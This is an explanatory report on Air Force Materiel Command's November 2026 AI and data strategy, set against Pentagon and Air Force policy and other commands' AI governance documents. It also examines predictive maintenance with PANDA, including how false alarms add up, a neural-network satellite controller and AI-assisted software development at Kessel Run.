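# Air Force Materiel Command's AI and Data Strategy of November 2026

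## What does Air Force Materiel Command do, and whose AI policy does it follow?

Air Force Materiel Command (AFMC) researches, buys, tests and maintains most of the equipment that the US Air Force uses. It is a major command, one of the large organisations that make up the Air Force, and has its headquarters at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, Ohio. In November 2026 it published a strategy and implementation plan ("the November plan") for adopting artificial intelligence, managing data and training its workforce. Under the plan, AI use cases go into CLARA, a registry that covers the whole Department of the Air Force. An AI use case is the use of AI for a particular task, such as predicting when an aircraft part will fail. MeriTalk reported that when the department launched CLARA, the department's data and AI office described it as a central place for sharing information about AI projects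 and tracking their progress.

The command's AI policy has to follow the AI strategies of the two departments above it, both issued in the first four months of 2026. The command belongs to the Department of the Air Force, which runs both the Air Force and the Space Force. That department is part of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025 ("the Pentagon" for short).

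### The command and its six centres

Air Force Materiel Command has nearly 89,000 military and civilian employees at 190 locations, according to a fact sheet it updated in June 2026. The command dates from July 1992. Six centres do most of its work.

| Centre | Headquarters | Staff | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Wright-Patterson, Ohio | more than 11,000 | Develops new technology for air, space and cyber operations, from basic research to prototypes |
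| Life Cycle Management Center | Wright-Patterson, Ohio | nearly 21,000 | Buys aircraft, engines, munitions and electronic systems, and manages them until they retire |
| Test Center | Edwards, California | nearly 20,000 | Tests aircraft, weapons and software in flight and on the ground |
| Sustainment Center | Tinker, Oklahoma | about 40,000 | Overhauls aircraft and engines, and runs the supply of parts |
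| Nuclear Weapons Center | Kirtland, New Mexico | more than 2,300 | Manages the Air Force's nuclear bombs and missiles, and the systems for commanding them |
| Installation and Mission Support Center | San Antonio, Texas | more than 3,000 | Supports 83 bases with engineering, security, finance and services for families |

The staff figures in the table add up to about 97,000, well above the command's own total. Perhaps some centres count contractors, or some of the numbers are older than others. The proportions are still clear enough, with about two in five of these people working at the Sustainment Center. In the Air Force, sustainment means keeping equipment usable after purchase, through maintenance, repair, spare parts and upgrades. The heaviest work happens in three depots, which are in effect factories for taking aircraft apart and putting them back together. They are at Tinker, Hill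 in Utah and Robins in Georgia. The centre supports aircraft ranging from the B-52 bomber to the F-35 fighter.

Alia-Novobilski, writing for the command in *Astute financial management leads to $82.9 billion Fiscal Year 2025 execution*, reported that it committed $82.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Of this, $25.3 billion went to research, development and testing, $24.6 billion to buying equipment, $21.1 billion to flying hours and the upkeep of weapon systems, $9.4 billion to bases and $3.3 billion to day-to-day operations. These five sums add up to slightly more than the total. The command also ran a $23.8 billion working capital fund, which it uses to supply parts and repairs to units that then pay for them. The $82.9 billion probably excludes this fund, since including it would count the same money twice.

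The command spends much of this money through contracts. In fiscal 2025 its contracting staff signed or changed contracts 57,600 times, committing $69.4 billion. Alia-Novobilski puts that at 74.6% of total Air Force spending, evidently meaning spending through contracts. So when the Pentagon changes what an AI contract must contain, AFMC staff handle a good share of the resulting paperwork.

### One part and its records

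The path of a single turbine blade shows why the command accumulates so much data. Turbine blades are the small metal vanes that hot gas spins inside a jet engine. The blade in this example is hypothetical, but its path follows the command's usual division of labour.

Researchers at the laboratory develop an alloy or a coating that survives more heat, and they keep the results for every sample they stretched, heated and broke. At Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, where the Test Center has its wind tunnels and engine test cells, engineers run the finished engine under flight temperatures and pressures and record how it behaves. A program office at the Life Cycle Management Center negotiates the contract, which comes with prices, serial numbers and, if the Air Force paid for the rights to them, the manufacturer's drawings.

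Once the engine is in service, squadron mechanics log its hours and faults. A directorate at Tinker oversees the fleet and keeps more than 22,000 engines running for the Air Force and partner nations. Eventually the engine comes off the wing and goes to a depot, where mechanics measure the blade, repair or scrap it, and charge their hours to the job. Someone in a supply office estimates how many replacement blades to order, sometimes years ahead.

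To predict when the next blade will crack, an analyst needs most of these records at once, and the records must identify each blade consistently. They are seldom kept in one place. In AFA's *Accelerating AI* (2026), a panel that the Air & Space Forces Association held on 24 February, Jess Salzbrun of the engine maker GE Aerospace described the J85, the engine of the T-38 training jet. Its maintainers have to manage some 6,000 parts. GE, the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for all the services, each keep their own authoritative records on those parts, and the Air Force sometimes has several sets. GE has built a shared platform that pools the records and shows fleet managers every morning which part is most likely to hold up a repair some weeks later.

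Chris Brown of Virtualitics, a company that sells software for predicting maintenance, told the same panel that most supply and readiness records in the Pentagon are still kept in Excel spreadsheets. For example, a mechanic can take the last aircraft door out of the bin without anyone knowing that it is time to order more. Both speakers sell products that organize such records, so they have a reason to emphasize the problem. But Susan Davenport, who chaired the panel and has no such product to sell, also called finding data "a persistent challenge". She is the chief data and AI officer of the Department of the Air Force, responsible for its policy on both.

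Bad records cost money even without AI. In fiscal 2025, the command's finance staff worked to get the depots to verify their workloads sooner, because understated labour hours lead to budgets that are too small. They also found $161.7 million, equal to 496,188 hours of labour, that they could return to maintaining weapon systems, according to Alia-Novobilski.

The shortage of parts itself is far larger. *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Air Force leaders put the gap in the supply of aircraft parts at $14 billion in September. Data alone can't close that gap, which is mainly a matter of money, but the command can use good records to decide which parts to buy first. As of August 2026, the Air Force was still in the early stages of experimenting with AI that predicts failures, and its Rapid Sustainment Office was largely responsible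 for finding tools worth spreading across the service (DefenseScoop, 2026).

### The Pentagon's orders of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders and commanders the six-page memorandum that sets the AI policy the command follows, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He based it on an executive order in which President Trump committed the United States to AI "dominance". The memorandum told every part of the department to become "AI-first", which means redesigning work around current AI rather than just adding AI to existing work.

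Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show how. Three concern fighting. In Swarm Forge, combat units and technologists compete to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) for managing battles and planning campaigns. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two more projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Project Grant has to do with deterrence, but Hegseth described it too abstractly to tell what it involves.

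The remaining two are closest to AFMC's daily work. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the press release accompanying the memorandum, names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples. Enterprise Agents is an effort to write the playbook for building AI agents that do office work.

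Around these projects Hegseth set a series of deadlines, most of them counted from the date of the memorandum.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days from a refusal | Any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office | Justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering |
| 30 days (8 February) | The military departments and other components | Hand over catalogues of their data and systems |
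| 30 days (8 February) | The military departments, combatant commands and agencies | Name at least three projects of their own to follow the seven |
| 30 days (8 February) | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | Appoint a lead for AI integration |
| 60 days (10 March) | Each service and component | Submit a plan for hiring and developing AI talent |
| 90 days (9 April) | Chief Digital and AI Office | Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models, as a main criterion in buying them |
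| 180 days (8 July) | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services |
| Six months (9 July) | The seven projects | Give a first demonstration with a real user |

AI companies commonly attach usage policies to their models, and these can prohibit uses that the law permits. Hegseth's "any lawful use" wording means that he wants models without such limits on lawful military use. This is one of the memorandum's more concrete orders for AFMC because the command handles so many contracts.

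Other orders have no end date. The Pentagon is to field the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and to make that speed a main criterion when it buys them. Managers who buy AI systems must require modular designs, so that another company can replace one component without help from the original contractor. Whether a tool keeps its funding will depend largely on data on how much people use it and what difference it makes to the mission. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It can therefore waive most of the military's own regulations, but not an act of Congress such as the Privacy Act.

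Hegseth told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how far a system does what people intend. He also offered no evidence that slowness is the greater danger, but commands have to plan on the basis of his judgement about priorities.

The Department of the Air Force moved quickly on the first deadlines. At the February panel, Davenport said that it had catalogued some 460 systems in Advana, the Pentagon's shared data platform, and had named six follow-on projects where Hegseth had asked for three. She called the catalogue "only step one" and said the next is to describe the data inside each system. The department's plan for AI talent followed in April. One of its main proposals, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*,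 is a career path for technical experts who do not want to become managers.

### The Air Force department's strategy of April 2026

Davenport also told the panel that the department's own AI strategy would come out "in the next several days" and was already on the desk of Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force. It came out eight weeks later. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared the document for publication on 17 April and announced its release three days later in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, together with a companion Data Strategy. ExecutiveGov noted that the Data Strategy includes a data mesh, an arrangement in which each unit keeps and publishes its own data under common rules, with a shared catalogue.

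The AI Strategy is twelve pages long and full of fives. Five "mission areas" are the places where the department wants to use AI: decisions in combat, readiness and sustainment, office work, training and simulation, and research and modernisation. AFMC has a hand in nearly all of them, and sustainment and research are its main business. Then come five "strategic imperatives", the changes that the department thinks it has to make:

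- **Unleash the power of data.** Make data trustworthy, easy to find and ready for AI, while leaving it with the units that know it best.
- **Accelerate an AI-first culture.** Set out what staff should be able to do with AI, and give them tools to practise on.
- **Build the enterprise AI ecosystem.** Provide shared, pre-approved systems for developing, testing and deploying models, so that each unit does not build its own.
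- **Drive agile adoption and process reform.** Get AI tools out of the prototype stage and into general use, with faster software updates.
- **Modernize assurance for an AI-paced world.** Speed up security checks and validation, and prepare for attacks aimed at AI in particular.

The department plans to reach its goals through five "building blocks." They share much with the imperatives but are more useful to read because the department sets out who does what for each one.

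Under data, technology and infrastructure, the department promises cloud computing as well as computers on aircraft and at remote bases, where connections are poor. The talent and workforce block covers tiered training, from basic AI literacy for everyone to managing AI agents. Under partnerships, the department is to buy proven commercial products where they are good enough and develop only what is unique to war. It also favours the leading AI laboratories, and elsewhere in the strategy it gives priority to vendors that accept any lawful use. The change management block is based on the idea that a new tool achieves little unless people redesign the work around it. The last block, governance and oversight, includes a new mandate for the department's Data and AI Board to shift from managing risk to removing barriers.

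The strategy names no major command. Most of the duties outside headquarters fall to "Mission Owners", people with authority to decide within an area of work. They must identify the most important datasets and bring them up to the Pentagon's VAULTIS standard, which requires data to be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. They must also let their people attend training, find processes that AI could improve, and report bureaucratic friction. Presumably many of these owners work at AFMC, in program offices and depots. But the department put off deciding who decides what, and who takes over a tool when it passes from developers to users, until it writes "implementation guidance".

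The main gap in the department's strategy is how it will be carried out. The strategy set out to explain the "what" and "why" of adopting AI, and the department promised a separate implementation plan for the rest. The strategy has no deadlines, budget figures or numerical targets. Air Force Times pointed out that the promised plan had no release date, and the department does not appear to have published it since. The plan may exist as an internal document; the strategy itself still carries markings from when it was not for public release. As far as the public record shows, AFMC wrote its November strategy before the department had explained how the department-level strategy would work.

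### Strategies, plans and instructions

How much this matters depends on what kind of document each one is. A strategy sets a direction and gives reasons for it. An implementation plan turns that direction into tasks, and a good one gives each task an office, a date and a measure of success. An instruction is a standing rule that Air Force personnel must follow until someone replaces it or grants a waiver.

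Air Combat Command, the major command in charge of most fighter units, has written an instruction of this last kind. It describes the 31-page document as "prescriptive guidance for data and AI governance". The instruction implements a list of higher-level policies, including Hegseth's memorandum, a White House budget office memorandum on the use of AI in federal agencies, a framework for managing AI risk from NIST (the US standards agency), and an older Air Force instruction on data sharing and data stewardship. A data steward is answerable for the quality, description and sharing of a set of data. The department's April strategy is not on the list, perhaps because the instruction came first. The instruction shows that a major command can turn Pentagon policy into binding rules without waiting for the department's implementation plan.

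A document's title is a poor guide to how binding it is. Hegseth called his memorandum a strategy, but it works as an order, because he repeatedly writes "I direct", then names an office and often a date. The department's April document is also called a strategy but is mostly a statement of intent, though it does say what mission owners "must" do. Air Education and Training Command, the major command that recruits and trains airmen, called its document guidance. Its commander, who signed *AETC IT, Data & AI Strategic Guidance 2026* (2026) in August 2026, expects leaders at every level, down to line instructors, to overcome resistance to the change. The command intends to pay for its new tools itself by getting rid of redundant ones.

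## What did the command publish in November 2026, and how binding is it?

Little is clear about the November plan beyond its broad subject. The unknowns include its exact title and date, who signed it, the order of its goals, the office responsible for each, the deadlines, the measures of progress and the funding. The plan itself may well specify all of these, so these gaps aren't evidence that it is weak.

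It is hard to tell how binding the plan is. It works as an order to the whole command if AFMC's commander signed a list of tasks with offices and dates, but if a staff office issued a set of aims, the six centres can treat it as advice and fit it in around their other work. The words "implementation plan" suggest an order, though AFMC's 2023 strategic plan has only a one-page appendix on implementation, compared with three pages on how the plan fitted the department's priorities (Air Force Materiel Command, 2023). AFMC has had time to write something fuller since then, and in May 2025 it was already working with companies to turn shared ambitions for AI into strategies that people could act on.

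The closest comparisons are Air Combat Command's instruction and Air Education and Training Command's guidance, both from the months before November. Neither sets rules for AFMC as a whole, but they show two quite different ways a command can get its people to act on AI.

| | Air Combat Command | Air Education and Training Command |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Instruction 90-7010, 27 May 2026 | Strategic guidance, 17 August 2026 |
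| Signatory | General Adrian Spain | Lieutenant General Clark Quinn |
| Who must act | Commanders at every level down to squadrons, plus a data officer and an AI officer at headquarters | Four headquarters offices, plus wing and group commanders |
| By when | Yearly self-assessments; a board sets any other dates | Implementation plans within 90 days; dates for six of 28 objectives |
| With what money | No set sum; commanders report what they lack | Savings from dropping redundant systems |
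| If they fail | Directions from the board and a catch-up plan | A review board can redirect or refuse funding |

### An instruction with few dates

Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), Instruction 90-7010, makes compliance mandatory on its first page. It covers all data and AI that serve the command's missions, and it binds every unit of the command as well as outsiders who have agreed to follow the command's rules or the department's. The Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve are exempt, as is the testing of products that the command is still considering buying.

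A Data & AI Board, made up mainly of directors from across the command, is at the top of the structure. It makes the final decision in disputes, including those over how to define a term in the command's glossary. Two officers at headquarters, one for data and one for AI, deal with the department's chief data and AI officer. The data officer has seven listed duties and the AI officer has fourteen, including monitoring AI systems in use, advising on which ones deserve investment, and arranging waivers.

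Most of the work falls to the commanders of wings, groups and squadrons, and of the numbered air forces above the wings. A wing consists of several squadrons and is often the main unit on a base. The commanders' main list has eleven requirements, which include cataloguing their data at the lowest level of the organisation, deciding which datasets matter most, mapping how data flows between systems, tracking training, and moving their people from old software to approved shared services.

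A commander needs a waiver to get out of these duties, and the Air Force marks requirements with a tier that shows who can grant one. A T-0 requirement comes from outside the Air Force, for instance from Congress or the Pentagon, and only that outside authority can waive it. The head of a major command can waive a T-2 requirement, and a wing commander can waive a T-3 one.

Air Combat Command rated the general duty to obey higher policy as T-0. This duty includes obeying the command's own instructions, although the command could presumably waive those itself. Meeting the Pentagon's minimum standards for metadata, the labels that describe a dataset, is T-2. Mapping the flow of data and appointing a team of data and AI stewards in writing are only T-3, and commanders have to appoint stewards only as far as "operational need" requires. A wing commander who is short of people could therefore excuse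 the wing from some of the most laborious work in the document. The Board reviews such waivers when a commander wants clarification or a second opinion.

Seven of the eleven requirements on the main list have no tier. These include cataloguing data, tracking training and completing the yearly self-assessment, which are arguably the core of the instruction. The text doesn't make clear who could excuse a unit from these seven requirements.

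The language about stewards is also ambiguous. The command calls their duties essential because they are "best practices", although a best practice is normally optional. Stewards can do the job full time or on top of another one, and commanders can pick them from any specialty. "The best stewards are found, not made," according to the instruction, which sounds like a way of managing without new posts.

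Units have no calendar deadlines, but some duties recur every year. The main one is a self-assessment, in which each organisation rates its own data and AI. It covers data governance, data quality and how well systems connect, as well as AI ethics and how the unit builds, deploys and tests models. The command promised to pass on specifications for the assessment from higher headquarters as they come out. Until there is a common scale, each unit will in effect decide how strictly to rate itself, so results will be hard to compare across wings.

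Other dates come from the Board, which publishes directions for commanders who have not fully carried out Pentagon or department policy. Such a commander may have to write a plan of action and milestones, a standard government document that lists a shortfall, the steps to fix it and a date for each step. A unit is therefore most likely to get a firm deadline after it has fallen behind.

The instruction contains no harsher penalty than that. Air Force publications that expose people to prosecution for disobedience usually carry a warning in the opening paragraph, and this one has none. A general can still hold a failure against a subordinate in a performance report, but the ordinary result of missing a requirement is more paperwork and more attention from headquarters.

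There is no budget either. The Board can request money for particular activities, and commanders must use the yearly budget cycle and site visits to report what they lack. A squadron's duty to catalogue its data begins right away, but the money for it may come a budget cycle or two later, if at all. This is a common complaint about mandatory instructions, and it probably explains why the command made so many of the laborious tasks easy to waive.

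The instruction is stricter about buying AI. Contracts must require vendors to follow Pentagon and department policy, and bar them from training or fine-tuning foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) on government-supplied data without the government's explicit prior approval. AFMC's Life Cycle Management Center buys the aircraft that Air Combat Command flies, so its contracting staff will probably encounter these clauses as a customer's demands, regardless of what AFMC put in its own plan.

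Air Combat Command also made an exception for units that already follow data standards from a higher authority, such as those for the Air Force's system of maintenance records. These units only have to register their datasets and meet the Pentagon's minimum for metadata, evidently so that mechanics do not have to follow two sets of rules for the same records. AFMC has the same problem on a larger scale, since its depots and program offices work with records that other organisations own.

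### Guidance with control over money

The document from Air Education and Training Command has a softer title, but Quinn calls it both "guidance" and a "directive" in the foreword. It has seven lines of effort. Three concern networks, spending on information technology and secure access to systems, and two concern data and analytics. The last two are about teaching people to work with data and AI, and using AI to train airmen faster.

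These lines contain 28 objectives, each with a measure and a responsible office. The directorate for operations and communications has eleven, the analysis directorate nine, the command's data office five and the planning directorate three. Assigning each objective to one office is an advantage over Air Combat Command's approach, where hundreds of commanders share the same duties. If the training command misses its target for cataloguing data, a single office can be asked why.

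The measures are also unusually specific. Of the 28, 24 have a definite target:

- 90% of the most important data should be good enough for AI to use.
- The data platform should take in 75% of the command's data automatically by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September of that year.
- Training for technical specialties should take 20% less time on average with the help of AI.
- 10% of a "targeted workforce" should earn a new certificate in data skills within 24 months.
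- All approved AI models should go through development and testing inside the command's own secure test environment.

The four objectives without a target include producing more pilots and improving students' test scores, which are what the command exists to do. The measure for pilots is a "measurable increase", which one extra pilot would satisfy.

Fewer objectives have deadlines than targets. Only six have a deadline, either 24 months or fiscal 2028. The guidance also lacks baselines. For example, the command wants to cut redundant spending on information technology by 25%, but nobody can check this until someone decides which spending is redundant and adds it up. An office could make the target easier to meet by defining redundant spending broadly at the start.

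The command left the details to implementation plans, which the responsible offices had 90 days from publication to write. That puts the deadline at about 15 November 2026 if the command published the guidance on the day Quinn signed it. The plans must set out tasks and subtasks, phased timelines, the resources each task needs, and the risks, especially those of switching off old systems. The guidance already contains "measures of effectiveness", which track whether the work achieved anything. The plans must add "measures of performance", which track whether people did the work, such as how many instructors took a course.

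If AFMC meant the same thing by "implementation plan" as the training command does, the November plan should contain timelines and resources as well as goals. The U.S. Space Force's *Data and AI FY2025 Strategic Action Plan* (2025) has this kind of detail, with a deliverable, a responsible party and a due date for each activity. The activities include appointing data and AI officers in each field command, the Space Force's rough equivalent of a major command.

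The training command's most distinctive choice was to fund its new tools from savings in money and staff time. It plans to rent new software online where possible instead of installing it on its own machines. A single office is to take over the management of all information technology programs. The command expects to save a quarter of the overhead on such projects, but it describes this as "up to" 25% in the summary and "at least" 25% in the objectives. It will presumably have to settle on one before budgeting for the savings.

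Paying this way has an obvious attraction, because the command can start without waiting for Congress. It also has some problems:

- **Timing.** A unit usually has to run the old system until the new one works, so it pays for both for a while. The command wants its 20% cut in the cost of keeping up old software by fiscal 2028, at about the time when several of the improvements are due.
- **Permission.** Higher headquarters require the command to keep some of the old systems. The command says that it will seek waivers for these and hold on to the money, but others will decide whether it gets them.
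- **Purpose.** Congress votes money for particular purposes. Funds for running an old system can't automatically pay for developing a new one.

The guidance has more force than its title suggests, because an IT Investment Review Board oversees the implementation plans, receives quarterly reports and can redirect or refuse funding for anything that falls short of the command's standards. The board can act on a project within months. Wing and group commanders are also personally responsible for getting their organisations to adopt the new tools, though the command did not say what happens if they fail to do so.

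The board's power to refuse money works well against an office that wants to buy something, but it has little effect on a unit that is happy to keep using its spreadsheets and old software, unless the board also cuts the funding for those. The command intends to do this, but it will be harder because every old system has users who depend on it.

### How the November plan could bind AFMC

A hypothetical goal for AFMC would be to make the repair records of the engine depot at Tinker ready for AI. Under rules like Air Combat Command's, the depot's leaders would have an ongoing duty to catalogue and label the records and would rate their own progress once a year. If they fell behind, they would have to give headquarters a plan for catching up. Under rules like the training command's, one office would have to get, say, 90% of the records up to standard, and a board could delay the depot's next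 software purchase if the work stalled.

The first arrangement lasts longer because an instruction stays in force when the commander changes. Guidance depends more on the person who signed it, and Air Force commanders commonly move on after two or three years. The second arrangement is likely to produce results sooner because it comes with numbers and a way to withhold money. AFMC could use both by turning parts of the November plan into an instruction later and putting the rest under a board that controls funds.

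AFMC would find it harder than the training command to fund the plan from savings, because much of its money is for particular aircraft, weapons and research programs. If AFMC charged new AI tools to the depots, flying units would probably pay for them through higher prices for work such as engine overhauls.

On the other hand, AFMC writes contracts, which the other two commands mostly do not. A contract requirement legally binds the supplier and comes with remedies, such as withholding payment, that are not available when a squadron ignores an instruction. If the plan changes what AFMC asks of companies that sell it AI or hold its maintenance data, those changes could be the plan's most enforceable part, provided that program offices write them into new contracts. Existing contracts are harder to change, since AFMC would usually have to negotiate and might have to pay.

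Some of what the plan covers would be binding without it. AFMC has to follow Hegseth's memorandum and the White House rules on AI in federal agencies. Its employees also have to register AI use cases, a requirement that Air Combat Command traces to a department memorandum of November 2024. The plan adds to these duties only where it goes beyond them, for instance by setting a new deadline, naming an office or committing a sum of money.

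The Department of the Air Force still has to publish its own implementation plan. When it does, AFMC may have to change whatever offices and dates it added in November.

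## What does the command use AI for, and what is the plan meant to change?

AFMC uses AI to forecast which aircraft parts will fail, write software and draft documents, and its researchers have used a neural network to steer a satellite. The evidence that these uses work ranges from figures from the fleet to a single successful test or an instructor's estimate.

### Forecasting failures with PANDA

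The Life Cycle Management Center considers predictive maintenance its most prominent use of AI. Its Rapid Sustainment Office developed PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant) for this work with the software company C3 AI. The Department of the Air Force made PANDA its "system of record", or official tool, for predictive maintenance in 2023, hoping the whole service would use the same tool.

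PANDA has two methods, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*, a page of questions and answers for users. "Enhanced reliability centered maintenance" predicts failures from records of past ones, which may show, for example, that a certain type of fuel pump rarely lasts beyond 900 flying hours. "Sensor based algorithms" use readings from the aircraft to detect when a component is getting worse, for example when a pump begins to run hot. Failure records are useful even for old aircraft with few sensors, but identifying an individual pump that is wearing out early requires sensor readings.

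The output is a recommendation to replace a part, or an alert that one is about to fail. Mechanics can then do the work at a convenient time, supply staff can send a spare to the right base in advance, and planners can pick the aircraft in the best condition for a mission. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Lasher, a maintenance specialist in the Rapid Sustainment Office, said that in the past maintainers, engineers and supply staff each looked at their own data.

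The best published result comes from the B-1 bomber. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record* (2023), Lasher credited the forecasts with "a complete elimination of unscheduled breaks" and a 51% cut in unscheduled maintenance hours on the systems they covered. The article does not give the number of systems, the period, or the hours of scheduled work that mechanics did instead. Replacing parts early swaps unplanned work for planned work, so total hours may have fallen by much less than half.

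The B-1 may also be a favourable case, because an office that asks for a tool will probably get more out of it than one required to use it. Naval Technology reported that GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found no service-wide approach to predictive maintenance in the Air Force. Officials told GAO that they had chosen the B-1 and the KC-135 tanker partly because the people responsible for maintaining those aircraft had pushed for predictive maintenance.

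Hardin reported in *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* that, by 2023, PANDA was used for 16 types of aircraft and routinely produced more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts. Hardin did not say over what period it produced that many, or how many of the alerts were right.

The Air Force has since raised the ceiling of C3 AI's contract for the system from $100 million to $450 million, for work up to October 2029, according to GovCon Wire's *Air Force Awards $450M Contract Modification to C3 AI*. The ceiling is the most the Air Force may order, and it doesn't have to order that much. The first order under the new ceiling was for $13 million and pays for adding more aircraft and more sensor-based algorithms, according to AIwire's *C3 AI Awarded $13M Task Order to Expand Predictive Maintenance Program* (2025).

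### How false alarms add up

An invented example shows why the share of correct alerts matters. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 pumps of the same type, and 20 are about to fail. A model flags 18 of those 20, or 90%. It also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound pumps, or 5%. Mechanics get 67 alerts, of which only 18, or 27%, are correct.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a model like this. The model classifies 949 of the 1,000 pumps correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly and be useless. Most of the alarms are false because failures are rare. If 200 of the pumps were about to fail, the same model would raise 220 alarms, and 180 would be correct.

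Suppose that preventing a failure saves $50,000 in cancelled flights and rushed repairs, and that each needless removal costs $10,000 in labour and testing. The table shows what happens if engineers reduce the false-alarm rate while the model still catches 18 of the 20 failures. Alarm counts are rounded to whole pumps.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share that are right | Net saving |
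|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 67 | 27% | $410,000 |
| 2% | 20 | 38 | 47% | $700,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 28 | 64% | $800,000 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% spares mechanics 39 needless removals and nearly doubles the saving. Catching the last two failures while false alarms stay at 5% would add only $100,000.

The calculation would be different for a part whose failure could bring down an aircraft. If each failure cost $1 million, catching the last two would be worth $2 million, which would justify accepting many false alarms. Engineers usually have to trade one kind of error against the other. A model that flags parts on weaker evidence catches more failures but also flags more sound parts, so the right setting for an engine blade is different from the right setting for a cabin light.

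These rates are hard to measure in real fleets. Once a mechanic has replaced a flagged pump, nobody can see whether it would have failed. Someone has to test the old pump and record the result, and the records have to show that it was removed because of a forecast. In 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* recommended a standard way of marking parts removed for this reason across the Pentagon. Without one, an office will struggle to tell how many of its alerts were worth acting on.

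### Getting mechanics to act on a forecast

False alarms also reduce trust. In the example, a mechanic who checks the pump after every alarm finds nearly three sound pumps for each bad one, and may well start ignoring the alarms. Officials from all the services told the inspector general that overburdened staff hesitate to work on something that "is not broken yet", according to The Cipher Brief. The inspector general's audit found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* listed workforce culture, limited funding, and flaws in data and algorithms among the causes.

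AFMC had trouble getting people to use PANDA itself. In 2023 the Rapid Sustainment Office asked a team of the command's promising junior staff how to increase use of the system, which had been the official tool for about six months at the time. Kline's *ATAC seeks to improve the utilization of PANDA* quotes Daniel Golem, a team member, as saying, "The tool is great, but we found reasons why it isn't being used."

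The team briefed the Air Force's acquisition chief in November 2023 and proposed six fixes, including a pilot program, better criteria for which parts are eligible, simpler measures of success and a review of how analysts process the data. These proposals suggest that people did not agree on which parts to forecast or how to tell whether a forecast had helped. The Rapid Sustainment Office and the logistics staff at Air Force headquarters agreed to champion the recommendations, but it is unclear how much PANDA's use has grown since then.

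A tool that saves mechanics trouble right away may be easier to spread. *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a 'revolution' in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) describes AMATS, a system for finding faults in the C-130J transport aircraft. Roza credits airmen with developing it and does not mention AFMC. When the Air Force first bought the C-130J, it did not buy access to detailed data from the aircraft's systems, because it believed the aircraft could more or less diagnose itself. Mechanics got warnings about as informative as a car's "check engine" light, so they resorted to "swaptronics", which means replacing the part most likely to be faulty, then the next most likely, often at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars per part.

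Mechanics can use AMATS to read the fault data, find out which part broke and why, and forecast when it might break again. Roza says the system has saved $180 million in maintenance costs, but such a figure depends on an estimate of how many parts mechanics would otherwise have replaced, which is hard to check. AMATS has an obvious appeal to mechanics because it helps them with an aircraft that is already broken, while a PANDA forecast gives them extra work on one that still flies.

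### Steering a satellite

The Air Force Research Laboratory uses AI in experiments rather than in everyday work. Air Force Materiel Command says the laboratory's AI agents flew an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, on a three-hour flight in July 2023. Three years later, the laboratory announced that a neural network had controlled which way a satellite pointed. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer writes.

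The laboratory trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gets a numerical reward for good ones. After further tests in simulation and in the laboratory, staff sent it by radio to a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard box-shaped units. Such a controller normally receives readings of where the satellite is pointing and how fast it is turning, and issues commands to turn it. The network steered the satellite to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions within a single orbit and without human intervention, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026). Safety software designed to take over from the network ran only in "shadow mode", so engineers could see how it would have responded.

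The laboratory published no figures for how accurately the network pointed the satellite, and no comparison with an ordinary controller. The test therefore shows that the method can work in orbit, but not that it works better than existing controllers. It might save engineers time, because they have to adjust conventional controllers by hand. Space Daily gave this reason in its account of an earlier German test, in which a team from Würzburg also trained a network in a simulator and then used it to control the orientation of a satellite called InnoCube.

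### Writing software at Kessel Run

Kessel Run is an Air Force software organisation in the department's acquisition portfolio for command, control, communications and battle management. AFMC includes Kessel Run's work in the command's AI news. On 3 and 4 June 2026, about 30 Kessel Run leaders and specialists took a course in building applications with AI tools. Some had little or no experience with them.

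Each team started from a "user story", a short description of what somebody needs a program to do. With AI writing much of the code, the team was to have a working application live by the end of the second day. According to Blumenstein's *Kessel Run goes hands on with AI to speed software delivery*, the instructor, Jeff Rodanski, estimated that building such an application two or three years earlier would have taken four to six months. He also said that one person can now do the work of a whole team.

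AI has made this kind of programming much faster, but Rodanski's estimate isn't a measurement. The course also supplied the computing environment and in-person coaches, so participants skipped much of the usual setup. A small new application is also the easiest case. Software that controls real operations has to connect to old systems, pass security checks and keep working for years, and the course did not test how much AI speeds up that work.

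The effect on how AFMC buys software may matter more than the applications themselves, because AFMC negotiates many software contracts. Jennifer McBee, Kessel Run's deputy division chief, said that when a vendor quotes four months for a job, staff who know the tools can answer that they could do it in a day. They will sometimes be wrong, for the reasons above, but an official who has built something with AI can better question why the work would take four months.

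### Chatbots and paperwork

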